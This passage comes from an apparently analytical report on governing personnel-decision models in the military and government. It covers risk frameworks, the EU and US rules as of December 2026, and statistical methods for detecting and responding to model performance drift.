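The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations of any kind. It groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions. "Govern" assigns responsibility, "map" records a system's purpose and setting, "measure" tests it, and "manage" decides what to do about the risks. The framework includes monitoring a system in operation and having a way to switch it off if its results no longer fit its intended use. Because the framework is general, a personnel office has to identify the problems specific to its own decisions,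 such as the lack of recorded outcomes for rejected candidates.

Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* sets out more detailed questions from the US defence department's Responsible AI Toolkit. Teams have to consider whether the data are stale, whether the sample has too few people from some groups, and whether human bias affected the labels. They also have to consider which kinds of error it is better to minimise and whether feedback loops will make their measures out of date. Other questions are which failures they expect, how they would detect them, and whether they have a process for stopping the system or returning to an earlier version.

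Together, these questions touch on all five types of change. But a team can answer that it will update its data every year without knowing whether that is often enough.

| Scheme | Most likely to catch | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| RAND (Schulker and colleagues) | Groups the model already serves badly, and a move to higher stakes | Changes after the test |
| IDA (Gelder and colleagues) | Unsuitable data, software faults and users who misunderstand the model | New rules or duties, unless monitoring compares predictions with results |
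| NIST | Systems with no clear purpose or nobody in charge | Problems peculiar to personnel records |
| Defence toolkit (Tradewind AI) | Stale data, feedback loops and the lack of a plan for stopping | Failures the team did not expect |

If the Air Force publishes RAND's limits, officials will have a number to compare with the test results. Under the other three schemes, each team decides how much error is too much.

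An organization can also have a scheme without applying it. In *Modernizing Department of Defense Civilian Human Resources*, Crosby, Thompson and colleagues examined the use of AI in managing the department's more than 770,000 civilian employees. They observed little evidence of comprehensive strategies, either for the whole department or within its components. They interviewed only six officials and did not study uniformed personnel.

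### Law and policy in December 2026

Most of these schemes are advice. The table separates them from binding rules.

| Rule or scheme | Force in December 2026 | Checks after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for employment systems | Law, but the main duties start on 2 December 2027 | Required from that date |
| US memo on federal use of AI | Binding on federal agencies, with waivers | Required for high-impact uses |
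| Defence toolkit | Guidance, with an uncertain future | Teams plan their own |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Recommended |
| RAND and IDA schemes | Researchers' advice | IDA recommends monitoring; RAND recommends expanding use gradually |

The European Union's AI Act classifies many personnel models as "high-risk". ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the high-risk uses as recruitment, selection, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring. The act exempts some systems that pose little risk, but not those that profile individuals, for example by scoring their likely performance or departure. A model that only forecasts how many people will leave probably falls outside the high-risk category.

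The duties on high-risk employment systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) records. Other parts of the act already apply, including a ban on most systems that infer employees' emotions at work.

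From December 2027, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to collect and analyse evidence of how their systems perform after sale. Employers will have to monitor the systems, assign people to oversee them and tell workers about them. Some of the official guidance is unfinished. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that the European Commission had published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists further guidance the Commission has to issue.

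Systems already on the market when the duties start are generally subject to them only if their design later changes significantly, though separate rules apply to systems used by public authorities. This grace period leaves a gap, because a model whose design stays the same can still fail when the course, the form or the applicants change.

The act also excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army's own model for promoting officers would probably be exempt. A commercial hiring tool would not become exempt just because a defence ministry was one of its customers.

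The main binding rules on AI for U.S. federal agencies are in a 2025 memo from the Executive Office of the President, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects certain interests, including a person's access to employment, whether or not a human oversees the decision. According to FairNow, a company that sells compliance software, federal employment decisions are among the uses that count as high-impact unless an agency documents why they are not.

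The memo covers learned models, however simple, but not software that only follows rules people wrote. In the Army's pilot for noncommissioned officers, it would therefore cover a model that learned to score evaluation reports, but might not cover a program that checks whether a soldier attended a required school.

Agencies must test high-impact systems before deployment and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews. The assessment must state the system's purpose and whether its data suit that purpose. People affected by a decision should be able to get a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. These protections would have helped Houston's teachers.

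Under the memo, agencies must monitor deployed systems for changes to the system, its data and the context of its use. This covers most of the failures in this section, although the memo sets no limit on how far accuracy may fall. The memo also counts a significant change of purpose as a modification of the system, and agencies must plan to reassess the system after such modifications. Agencies must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

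Small, short pilots can go ahead without the full set of checks if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, but must recertify the waiver every year and report it to the White House within 30 days.

The memo does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, and its rules on high-impact AI do not apply to intelligence agencies. Under federal law, however, a system used for routine administration, such as personnel management, is not a national security system merely because it supports military missions. The memo may therefore cover an unclassified model for Army promotions but might not cover one on a classified network. The public can't easily check how the Pentagon applies this distinction, because the memo exempts the department from the yearly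 inventory of AI uses that other agencies must publish.

The previous administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (White House, 2024) covered national security uses of AI and included a category for AI that affects federal personnel. It is unclear whether the present administration still applies the framework.

The status of the defence toolkit is also unclear. In January 2026 the secretary of the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the defence department, issued an AI strategy that puts speed first. He ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it and created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. It is uncertain whether the board can override the White House memo, which has its own waiver process.

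Defense One (2026) described "responsible AI" as one of the obstacles the strategy aims to remove. The strategy's section with that phrase in its title is mostly about ideological tuning and suppliers' restrictions on military use. Elsewhere, though, the secretary listed testing and evaluation among the areas where he wanted to eliminate "blockers".

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which produced the toolkit, changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). That article and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* both report that the office's existing programmes continue. A Marine Corps message on the new terminology left responsible-use rules unchanged. Neither the January strategy nor these reports mention the toolkit, so teams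 may still have access to it but not be required to use it.

The strategy could also create a new source of measurement change. It calls for the department to have the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. If a personnel office used one of those models to score evaluation reports, an updated version could score the same report differently, and the office would have little time to compare the old and new versions.

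## Detecting a decline in performance

Tests before deployment can't detect later changes, so an institution has to keep checking a model for as long as the model is in use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists rapid changes to a system's configuration among the reasons testers can't generalise from a particular test. An institution can check a model in four layers.

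| Layer | What staff compare | What it can detect | What it misses | When the evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New people's predictors with those in the training data | New kinds of people, new forms and missing fields | A change in what leads to the outcome | Before the decision |
| Scores | New scores with old ones | Input changes and software faults that affect the model's output | The same, plus input changes that cancel out | Before the decision |
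| Outcomes | Predictions with results | A loss of accuracy among people who have results | Errors about rejected people, and recent changes | Months or years later |
| Policy log | Official changes with the model's fields and assumptions | Changes that somebody announced | Gradual or unannounced changes, and the size of any effect | Often before the change |

### Inputs and scores

A common measure of change in an input is the population stability index (PSI). Analysts sort people into categories and write p for a category's share of the training data and q for its share of the new people. The index adds up one term for each category:

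PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q / p).

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A category that grows or shrinks adds a positive amount, and a category that stays the same adds nothing. When group A fell from 80% to 40% of the candidates for the course, the index was

(0.40 − 0.80) ln(0.40 / 0.80) + (0.60 − 0.20) ln(0.60 / 0.20) = 0.72.

Solozobov (2026) reports in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that banks and other financial firms commonly treat an index value above 0.2 as a significant shift. He criticises such thresholds for having no theoretical basis and unknown error rates. The table applies the index to the three changes the course went through in earlier examples.

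| | New mix of people | New syllabus | Easier entry test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability index | 0.72 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Average score (64% before the change) | 52% | 64% | 67% |
| Actual pass rate | 52% | 51% | 64% |

The index gives a strong alarm for the new mix of people, although the model's scores are still right for both groups. It is 0 for the new syllabus, even though that change made most of the model's predictions wrong. It also stays below the threshold for the easier test, which makes the model predict 30 too many graduates per 1,000 candidates.

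The index is also unreliable for small groups. If a field has ten equally common categories and the school checks 30 candidates, the index averages about 0.25 by chance alone. In more than a third of such checks, at least one category is empty, which makes q zero and the index infinite.

A category with no training records, such as the Army's new 49B career field, also makes the index infinite. Software often avoids this by replacing the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on that number. If 1% of officers are in a new field, replacing zero with 0.0001 adds 0.05 to the index, and replacing it with 0.000001 adds 0.09. Neither would reach 0.2, so staff also need a list of values that the training data never contained.

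An advantage of checking the model's scores instead of its inputs is that changes in fields the model barely uses have little effect on the scores. Checking scores also catches some measurement changes quickly. In the earlier example of Air Force reports, a strong officer's predicted chance of promotion fell from 86% to 50% when the writing style changed, and a similar fall across a whole force would be obvious on the first day. But changes in two inputs can cancel out. If recruits' fitness scores rise while their test scores fall, the average prediction may stay the same.

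### Why some failures leave no trace in the inputs

An input check can't catch every concept shift, however good the software is. Two schools might have identical candidates but different syllabuses, one old and one new. A monitor that uses only candidates' files receives the same kind of data from both schools, so it must raise alarms equally often at both. If it gives a false alarm in 5% of months at the school with the old syllabus, it also has only a 5% chance each month of raising an alarm at the school with the new one.

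The argument also applies to scores, because the model calculates them from the inputs. It holds for any method, however complex, unless analysts assume something about what can change, such as that the course never changes unless the candidates do.

Solozobov tested this limit on about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud-detection dataset. He introduced artificial changes into the data and hid the true outcomes for 30 to 180 days. His monitor, which combined several indicators that need no outcomes, detected covariate shift every time, whether alone or mixed with concept shift, though this perfect rate depends on how large he made the changes. It did not detect concept shift when the inputs stayed the same, and no change in the settings could have fixed that.

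### Waiting for outcomes

Comparing predictions with results can reveal the new syllabus's effect, but only after enough people finish the course. A standard formula gives the number of results needed to detect a fall in the pass rate from p₀ to p₁:

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. For the course, p₀ is the predicted 64% and p₁ is the actual 51%:

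n = [(1.645 × 0.48 + 0.84 × 0.50) / 0.13]² ≈ 87.

At 30 results a month, the school needs about three months to collect 87 results. The first people to take the new syllabus don't finish for six months, so the school detects the decline about nine months after the change. By then, about 270 people have started the course with wrong scores.

Smaller declines take much longer to detect.

| True pass rate (64% predicted) | Results needed | Months after the change |
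|---|---|---|
| 51% | 87 | 9 |
| 55% | 181 | 12 |
| 60% | 903 | 36 |
| 62% | 3,589 | 126 |

The calculation assumes that the whole effect appears at once, that the school tests only once, and that 64% is the exact rate under the old syllabus. (An estimate from 1,000 records has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.) It also assumes that the school admits both groups. If the school admits only As, it needs 35 results, because their pass rate fell further, from 70% to 50%. However, it then learns nothing about the Bs.

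The most doubtful assumption is that each result is independent. Classmates share instructors, weather and equipment, so their results tend to be correlated. Even a correlation of 0.05 within classes of 30 would multiply the required number of results by 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45. The school would then need 213 results, which would take about 13 months to collect.

Outcomes can also mislead even when they are complete, because a warning that led to successful help looks like a false alarm.

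### Checking every month

Few schools would wait for 87 results before looking at any. But if a school tests each month's results separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Retesting all the results so far each month raises the risk more slowly, but the school will still get a false alarm if it continues long enough.

A sequential test solves this problem by setting a limit that stays valid however often the school checks. Solozobov describes such tests as a potential tool for monitoring models whose outcomes arrive late. A simple version for the course works as follows.

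1. Before seeing any results, the school writes down the predicted pass rate, 64%, and a lower rate that it wants to detect, 51%.
2. It starts a running figure at 1.
3. For each person who passes, it multiplies the figure by 0.51 / 0.64, or about 0.80. For each person who fails, it multiplies the figure by 0.49 / 0.36, or about 1.36.
4. It raises an alarm if the figure ever reaches 20. Otherwise it carries on.

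The table lists a made-up series of results under the new syllabus. Each multiplier shows how much better or worse the lower rate explains the corresponding result.

| Month of results | Passes out of 30 | Month's multiplier | Running figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.78 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 17 | 1.16 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 15 | 3.38 | 44.9 |

The figure passes 20 in the fourth month of results, ten months after the syllabus changed.

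The limit of 20 keeps the school's chance of a false alarm to at most 5% over the whole life of the test. If the prediction is right, the average multiplier is 0.64 × (0.51 / 0.64) + 0.36 × (0.49 / 0.36), which is exactly 1, so the figure does not grow on average. A figure that starts at 1, never goes below zero and has an average multiplier of 1 at every step has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

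Because results can be checked at any time, the test needs about 130 of them instead of 87 to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall to 51%, which adds about six weeks. It can also miss smaller declines, because the figure tends to shrink if the true pass rate is above about 58%.

A long run of good results also delays detection. After a year in which the model was right, the figure would typically be only a few millionths, and it would take more than 400 results after a new decline began for it to reach 20. The school can avoid this delay by resetting the figure to 1 each year and whenever it records a change in policy. Each reset carries its own risk of a false alarm, of up to 5%.

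### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Researchers have tried to shorten the wait by estimating accuracy from the model's predicted probabilities. If a calibrated model gives someone a 70% chance of passing, a prediction that the person will pass has a 70% chance of being right. If it gives someone a 40% chance, a prediction that the person will fail has a 60% chance of being right. Averaging these chances of being right across everyone the model scores gives an estimate of its accuracy without waiting for outcomes.

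| Situation | Estimated accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original course | 0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 60% = 68% | 68% |
| New mix of people | 0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 60% = 64% | 64% |
| Easier entry test | 0.90 × 70% + 0.10 × 60% = 69% | 66% |
| New syllabus | 0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 60% = 68% | 49% |

The estimate is exactly right for the new mix of people, where the stability index raised an unnecessary alarm, but 19 percentage points too high for the new syllabus. Solozobov points out that this weakness is circular, because the method relies on calibration and concept shift destroys it. After such a shift, the estimate usually makes the model look better than it is, just when managers most need a warning.

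Covariate shift can also make the method unreliable. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), models calibrated on old data often lose their calibration when the mix of people changes. For example, a version of the course model that doesn't use group would still estimate its accuracy at 64% with the new mix of people, even though only 52% of them pass. Analysts can correct this by reweighting old records before they calibrate the scores, if the records distinguish the two groups.

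*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome from tabular data, the form of most personnel records. Several of the researchers work for NannyML, which makes monitoring software. In a related paper, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) compared plain average confidence with more complex estimates on synthetic data. The plain average often did better, but the best method depended heavily on the case.

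An estimate of a model's overall accuracy can be correct even when the estimate for a rare outcome is wrong. Suppose a model predicts that 900 of 1,000 service members will stay, with an average confidence of 92%, and that the other 100 will leave, with an average confidence of 60%. If 90% of the first group stay and 78% of the second group leave, the estimated and actual accuracy are both 88.8%, but the estimate is 18 points too low for the people predicted to leave.

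Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, addressed this problem by calibrating each predicted class separately and combining several measures of confidence. They tested the method in 6,572 settings across six tasks with natural and medical images. In real-world classification tasks, they reported that its estimates had 43% less error than those of the best earlier methods. They focused mainly on changes in how images are produced, such as a hospital scanning patients with different settings. Such changes resemble a new evaluation form more than a new syllabus, and the method was not tested on personnel records.

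### Changes in feature attributions

Another approach examines how the model arrives at its scores. A feature attribution divides a person's score among the predictors. In a simple linear model with unrelated predictors, each one contributes

aᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

where aᵢ is the predictor's weight, xᵢ is the person's value and μᵢ is the average value. If a fitness test has a weight of 0.2 and a soldier scores ten points above average, fitness adds two points to the soldier's score. The contributions add up to the difference between the soldier's score and the average score.

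*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) builds a monitor from each predictor's contribution to a model's predictions. The monitor calculates these contributions for people in the old data and for new people, then trains a second model to tell the two sets apart. If the second model's AUROC is well above 0.5, the contributions differ for the new people, and the second model's weights show which predictors are responsible.

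In one experiment, he created artificial data in which two predictors became more closely correlated while the distribution of each stayed the same. He then measured how closely each monitor's reading correlated with the size of the change, with 1 being a perfect correlation. In another experiment, he trained models on income data for white Americans and then added a growing share of people from a group absent from the training data.

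| What the monitor compares | Artificial data | Unseen group (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|
| Each input separately | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Model's scores (Wasserstein distance) | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Feature attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Checking each input separately failed completely on the artificial data, because no single input had changed. Attributions worked well in both experiments, but so did a simple comparison of the scores, so the main practical advantage of attributions is that they help analysts find the cause. When Mougan Navarro trained an income model on Californian data from 2014 and applied it elsewhere in 2018, the difference was largest in Puerto Rico, and place of birth was the most important predictor behind it.

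These correlations measure how well a monitor tracks changes in the people, not how well it predicts a loss of accuracy. Mougan Navarro also shows that his method can't detect concept shift without outcomes. After the syllabus changed, the course model would still give an A the same score for the same reason, so the attributions would not change.

Another method checks whether models disagree about new people, which may mean the old data are not enough to make reliable predictions about them. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor of this kind that is designed to ignore harmless shifts in the data. Its statistical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rate varied noticeably between runs.

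### Small groups and separate units

A decline within a small group takes much longer to detect. A group that supplies 10% of the course's intake produces three results a month. If the pass rate fell from 64% to 51% in that group alone, the school would still need 87 results from the group to detect the decline, and would find out almost three years after the change.

Checking many groups also creates false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% test for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The school can keep that chance to at most 5% by testing each group at 0.25%, but it would then need about 185 results from a group instead of 87.

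For very small groups, reading individual files is more useful than a statistical test. Staff can also compare selection rates before any outcomes exist. If boards usually invited about 40 officers from a branch and an algorithm invites eight, staff can see the difference as soon as the list appears. This comparison might have drawn attention to the military intelligence officers whom AutoCSL left out, but it would not have shown whether the algorithm or the earlier boards were right.

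Errors can also cancel out between units, so analysts should compare predictions with outcomes in each unit, while allowing for chance. In a class of 25 with a predicted pass rate of 64%, the expected number of passes is 16, but chance could easily produce anything from 12 to 20. A class whose true rate had fallen to 51% would usually have about 13 passes, which is within that range.

Analysts can get a steadier estimate by combining a unit's own results with the overall rate, a method called partial pooling. Suppose that 12 of the 25 pass, or 48%, and that true pass rates typically differ between classes by about five points. The class's own result then gets a weight of about 21%, and the estimate is

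0.21 × 48% + 0.79 × 64% ≈ 61%.

The pooled estimate moves closer to the class's own rate as more results arrive. Pooling prevents a commander from reacting to noise, but it also makes a real problem in a small unit look milder at first.

### Unfinished careers

A decline is also harder to detect in a model that predicts who will leave within two years, because many of the people it scored have not yet served that long. Suppose that 100 officers have been observed for two years and another 100 for only one. Ten officers in each group left in the first year, and 18 of the remaining 90 in the group observed for longer left in the second.

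| Method | Estimated share leaving within two years |
|---|---|
| Count everyone still serving as having stayed | 38 / 200 = 19% |
| Leave out the 90 unfinished careers but keep the ten recent departures | 38 / 110 = 35% |
| Combine the yearly rates | 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28% |

The last method is right if the newer group leaves at the same rate in its second year as the older group did. It estimates the first-year departure rate from 20 departures among 200 people and the second-year rate from 18 among 90. The Army's retention model makes a prediction for each period, so analysts can check its first-quarter predictions after three months, but they still have to wait to check those for the third year.

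A course has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because people who drop out get a result early, while people who pass get one only at the end. A school that counts results as they arrive will overestimate the failure rate at first, so it should count only classes that have finished.

Waiting for complete outcomes can leave a recent change out of a model's data, as happened at an online retailer that Duan and colleagues studied. The company built its model in September 2013. It needed a full year to learn whether a customer had stopped buying, so it left out everyone who had joined since October 2012, when its "buy one, get two free" offer began.

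The company discovered the loss of accuracy only when outcomes became available, months after it began using the model. But it could have looked for a problem earlier. It knew when the offer had begun, and because the predictors described each customer's first 30 days, it already had inputs for customers who had joined under the offer over most of a year.

### Override rates

Managers sometimes cite a low override rate, meaning that staff rarely reverse a model's recommendations, as evidence that it works. The Army made this kind of argument for AutoCSL. But the override rate depends on two things, how often the model is wrong and how often reviewers notice. If reviewers reverse only the errors they notice,

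override rate = error rate × share of errors noticed.

Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers notice and override 30% of the errors, so the override rate is 1.5%. Later the model is wrong in 15% of cases, but reviewers have come to trust it and notice only 10% of the errors. The override rate is still 1.5%, although the model is wrong three times as often.

A rising override rate is just as hard to interpret, since reviewers may have become more careful or less competent. Reviewers who see only a list of recommended people can't notice who is missing. The fall in wrongly excluded officers that General Rampy reported has the same limitation if the Army counted only exclusions that somebody noticed.

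An institution can estimate the share of errors that reviewers notice by adding test files with known mistakes. If reviewers find four of 20 mistakes, they notice about 20% of errors, so an override rate of 2% suggests an error rate of about 10%. With only 20 test files, however, the true share noticed could plausibly be from 6% to 44%, which would put the error rate between about 5% and 35%. The known mistakes must also resemble real ones, and staff must remove the test files before anyone makes a decision.

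### The policy-change log

The school's instructors knew about the new syllabus before the first class, months before its effects would appear in the results. A policy-change log makes such knowledge available to the people who monitor the model. Each entry records when a change starts, whom it affects, which predictor or outcome it could alter, and when the first results under the new rule will arrive.

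| Change | What it could affect | What analysts should compare |
|---|---|---|
| Army Fitness Test replaces the earlier test, June 2025 | The fitness score | The same soldiers' results on both tests |
| Air Force reports move from bullets to sentences, from 2023 | The text a model reads | Scores for each type of form |
| Navy begins Full Power Navy, February 2025 | Whether flagged sailors leave | Similar sailors with and without help |
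| Army requires earlier retirement requests, April 2026 | The meaning of having no request on file | Departure rates with and without a request |

The log also helps analysts interpret the other layers. A sudden jump in the stability index on the day a new form comes into use probably has a different cause from a gradual rise over two years. A policy change in the log may not have caused a later decline, because other things may have changed in the same month.

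A log can't show how large an effect will be, and it omits changes nobody reports. An instructor who gradually becomes stricter may not notice, and an office that alters a form may not know that a model uses it. Staff can add outside events, such as a sharp rise in unemployment, but only if they recognise that these matter. If people record every minor memo, the important entries become hard to find.

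### A schedule for the course model

Monitoring rules often combine several of these layers. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested one on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018, with yearly checks from 2010. Their rule combines the AUROC, the calibration error and the change in the inputs. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of people at each score.

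Their rule looks at the inputs first and does nothing if they have changed little, even if the other two measures have become much worse. This avoids unnecessary updates, but it would miss the new syllabus. The course model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.48, and its calibration error rose from zero to

0.80 × 20 + 0.20 × 15 = 19 percentage points,

while its inputs stayed exactly the same. Rahman and Tabassum also set their alarm levels for the two performance measures using results from the whole test period, which an office starting to use a model would not have.

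The school's schedule should therefore let any layer raise an alarm by itself.

| When | Check | Trigger | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change to the course, entry test, records or admission rules | Entry in the policy log | The change could affect a predictor, the teaching or the standard for passing | Chief instructor |
| Each intake, before admission | Unfamiliar values, version labels and the stability index | Any new value or version, or an index above 0.2 | Registrar |
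| Each intake, before admission | Scores for a fixed set of stored files | Any score that differs from the recorded one | Data analyst |
| Each month, for finished classes | Sequential test of the pass rate | The running figure reaches 20 | Data analyst |
| Every six months | Predicted and actual pass rates for each group | A gap of more than three standard errors | Data analyst |

The deputy commandant is responsible for the model and receives every alarm. Within five working days, the deputy commandant must record the likely cause and decide whether the school may keep using the scores during the investigation. A named substitute takes over when the deputy commandant is away. The chief instructor can't close an alarm about their own course.

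The school should time its checks according to how quickly its model's performance declines. Lee and colleagues found that the performance of the largest of their student models, on one measure combining precision and recall, fell fastest between the year of its training data and the next. A first check after two years would have come after the steepest part of the decline.

The six-monthly check would be more informative for As than for Bs, because about 144 of the 180 results come from As and only 36 from Bs. The 20-point fall among As after the new syllabus is more than five standard errors. The 15-point rise among Bs is less than two, so it would not trigger an alarm.

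## Updating, restricting or withdrawing a model

Institutions can retrain a model on the latest records when its performance declines, or on a schedule, as the Army did every year with AutoCSL. Retraining helps only if the new records represent the decisions the model will be used for next. Records that mix two entry tests don't meet this condition, nor do records of sailors who stayed because commanders helped them. The school's deputy commandant therefore needs to find out why performance declined before choosing a response.

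| Diagnosis | Response | What the response requires |
|---|---|---|
| The scores are too high or too low, but people are in the right order | Recalibrate | Recent results |
| A field has a new meaning | Convert the old values or the new ones | People measured both ways |
| New kinds of people have arrived | Collect outcomes, and let human reviewers decide these cases | Time, and a willingness to admit some of them |
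| The link between the file and the outcome has changed | Retrain | Results under the new rules for every group |
| People have responded to the scores | Retrain on unaffected records only | A comparison group or a sample of unaided judgements |
| Another office has found its own use for the scores | Narrow the use | An official with the power to refuse |
| No version does better than the alternative | Withdraw | A working alternative |

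Recalibration changes the probabilities attached to a model's scores but leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If the school raises its pass mark and the pass rates fall to 60% for As and 30% for Bs, staff can replace the score of 70% with 60% and the score of 40% with 30%. In a model with hundreds of weights, correcting the final score takes far fewer results than re-estimating every weight.

Recalibration can't correct a wrong ranking. Under the new syllabus, 50% of As and 55% of Bs pass, but the old scores rank As higher. A common method of recalibration, isotonic regression, finds the probabilities that best fit recent results without giving a higher old score a lower new probability. Here it would give everyone 51%. The school would correctly forecast 510 graduates, but the model could no longer distinguish between candidates. Retraining would give As 50% and Bs 55%.

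Rahman and Tabassum compared these options on their loan data. They assigned a cost of 1 to recalibrating, 5 to retraining and 6 to doing both, so retraining in each of the nine years cost 45. Updating the model only when a rule detected a problem cut that cost by about 73%, with a modest loss in AUROC, and made performance steadier from year to year. However, they chose this rule from 23 candidates using the same nine years, so it may do less well in other years. Steadiness is also an odd goal by itself, because a model can perform equally badly every year.

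### Old records and new ones

Suppose staff trace a decline to the new syllabus and decide to retrain the model. Group A's pass rate has fallen from 70% to 50%, but only 25 members of Group A have finished the new course. The school also has records of 100 members who took the old course. It can estimate the new pass rate from the 25 new records alone or from all 125.

The choice depends on two sources of error. Bias is how far the estimate would be from the truth on average, and sampling variance measures how much it would vary by chance from one set of records to another. The typical error, which statisticians call the root-mean-square error, is

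√(bias² + variance).

The new records have no bias. Their variance is 0.50 × 0.50 / 25 = 0.01, so the typical error is 0.10, or ten percentage points. In the pool, 80% of the records are old, which makes the estimate too high by an average of

0.80 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.16.

The variance of the pooled estimate is

0.80² × (0.70 × 0.30 / 100) + 0.20² × (0.50 × 0.50 / 25) ≈ 0.0017,

and its typical error is √(0.16² + 0.0017), or about 0.17. Adding the old records makes the estimate worse, even though it now rests on five times as much data.

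If the pass rate had fallen only to 65%, the pooled estimate would have a bias of 0.04 and a typical error of about 0.06. An estimate from the new records alone would still have a typical error of about 0.10, so pooling would be better.

| True new pass rate | 25 new records only | All 125 records | All 125, with each old record counting as one-sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
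| 65% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With these numbers of records, pooling is better if the rate has fallen by less than about 11 percentage points. But the school doesn't know how far it has fallen. The difference between the old and new rates in its records has a standard error of about 11 points, so the school can't reliably tell a fall of five points from a fall of 20 with 25 results. Instructors who know how much of the course has changed may be a better guide at this stage.

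The last column of the table shows a compromise in which each old record counts as one-sixth of a new one. It does about as well as the better of the other two methods in both cases. A rolling window, like the four years of data that IDA used to test RPM-A, is a cruder way to reduce the weight of old records, since a record counts fully until it reaches the age limit and then not at all.

### How quickly scoring keys age

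Much of the evidence on how long a personnel model lasts comes from biographical questionnaires, which employers have used since the 1920s. Each questionnaire has a scoring key that lists the points for each answer. *The Validity of the Weighted Application Blank as a Predictor of Tenure* (Kettlitz, 1993) describes the usual way to build a key. Analysts compare the application forms of successful and unsuccessful employees, give points to the answers that distinguish the two groups, and test the key on forms they had set aside.

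The reported lifetimes of these keys vary widely. Van Rijn (1992), in *Biodata*, a review for public employers, cites a 1971 book by England in which one questionnaire's validity fell from 0.74 to 0.07 in five years. Its scores accounted for 55% of the variance in the outcome at first and less than 1% by the end. Van Rijn also cites a 1978 study by Brown of a questionnaire that was still effective after 38 years, but gives no validity figures for it. According to Brown, it lasted because the employer kept the questions up to date, kept the key secret and had based the key on a very large sample. His result therefore doesn't show how long a key lasts without maintenance.

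With a small sample, answers that predict nothing can enter the key by chance. Suppose that 40% of both successful and unsuccessful employees would choose a certain answer, and that analysts score any answer whose popularity differs between the sampled groups by at least five percentage points. With 50 people in each group, the minimum that Kettlitz takes from England's book, this useless answer would enter the key about 60% of the time. With 5,000 in each group, it would almost never do so.

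A key full of such answers fails when it is first used on a new group. This can look like ageing if analysts compare the original figure with one from five years later. To measure ageing, they need to know how well the key worked at the start on people they had not used to build it. *The use of biodata for employee selection* (Breaugh, 2009) describes a key that predicted all five outcomes among the 475 employees used to build it but only two of the five in a separate group of 252. That loss could appear without any time passing, although the second group's smaller size also made real relationships harder to detect.

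Larger studies have found more durable scoring keys. Rothstein, Erwin and colleagues (1990), in *Biographical Data in Employment Selection*, built a key on about 10,000 supervisors in 39 organisations, keeping only the questions that worked in all five samples. They then tested it on about 11,000 other supervisors and reported that its validity was stable over time. Carlson, Scullen and colleagues (1999), in *Generalizable Biographical Data Validity Can Be Achieved Without Multi-Organizational Development and Keying*, tested a key developed in a single company in 1972 and 1973. By 1985, 7,334 managers in 24 other organisations had taken the questionnaire. The key's estimated validity was 0.53 among these managers and 0.52 in the original company, although the measures of success differed.

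Those managers answered the questions after they had already risen or failed to rise, so the study shows that the key could still distinguish between past careers, not that it could predict future ones. Validity can be much lower for prediction. In *Predictive validity of a management aptitude test battery*, a set of tests with its original weights had a validity in the middle 0.50s among managers whose success was already known. With the same weights, its validity for predicting later success was in the upper 0.30s. Both the passage of time and the greater difficulty of prediction could have contributed to the drop.

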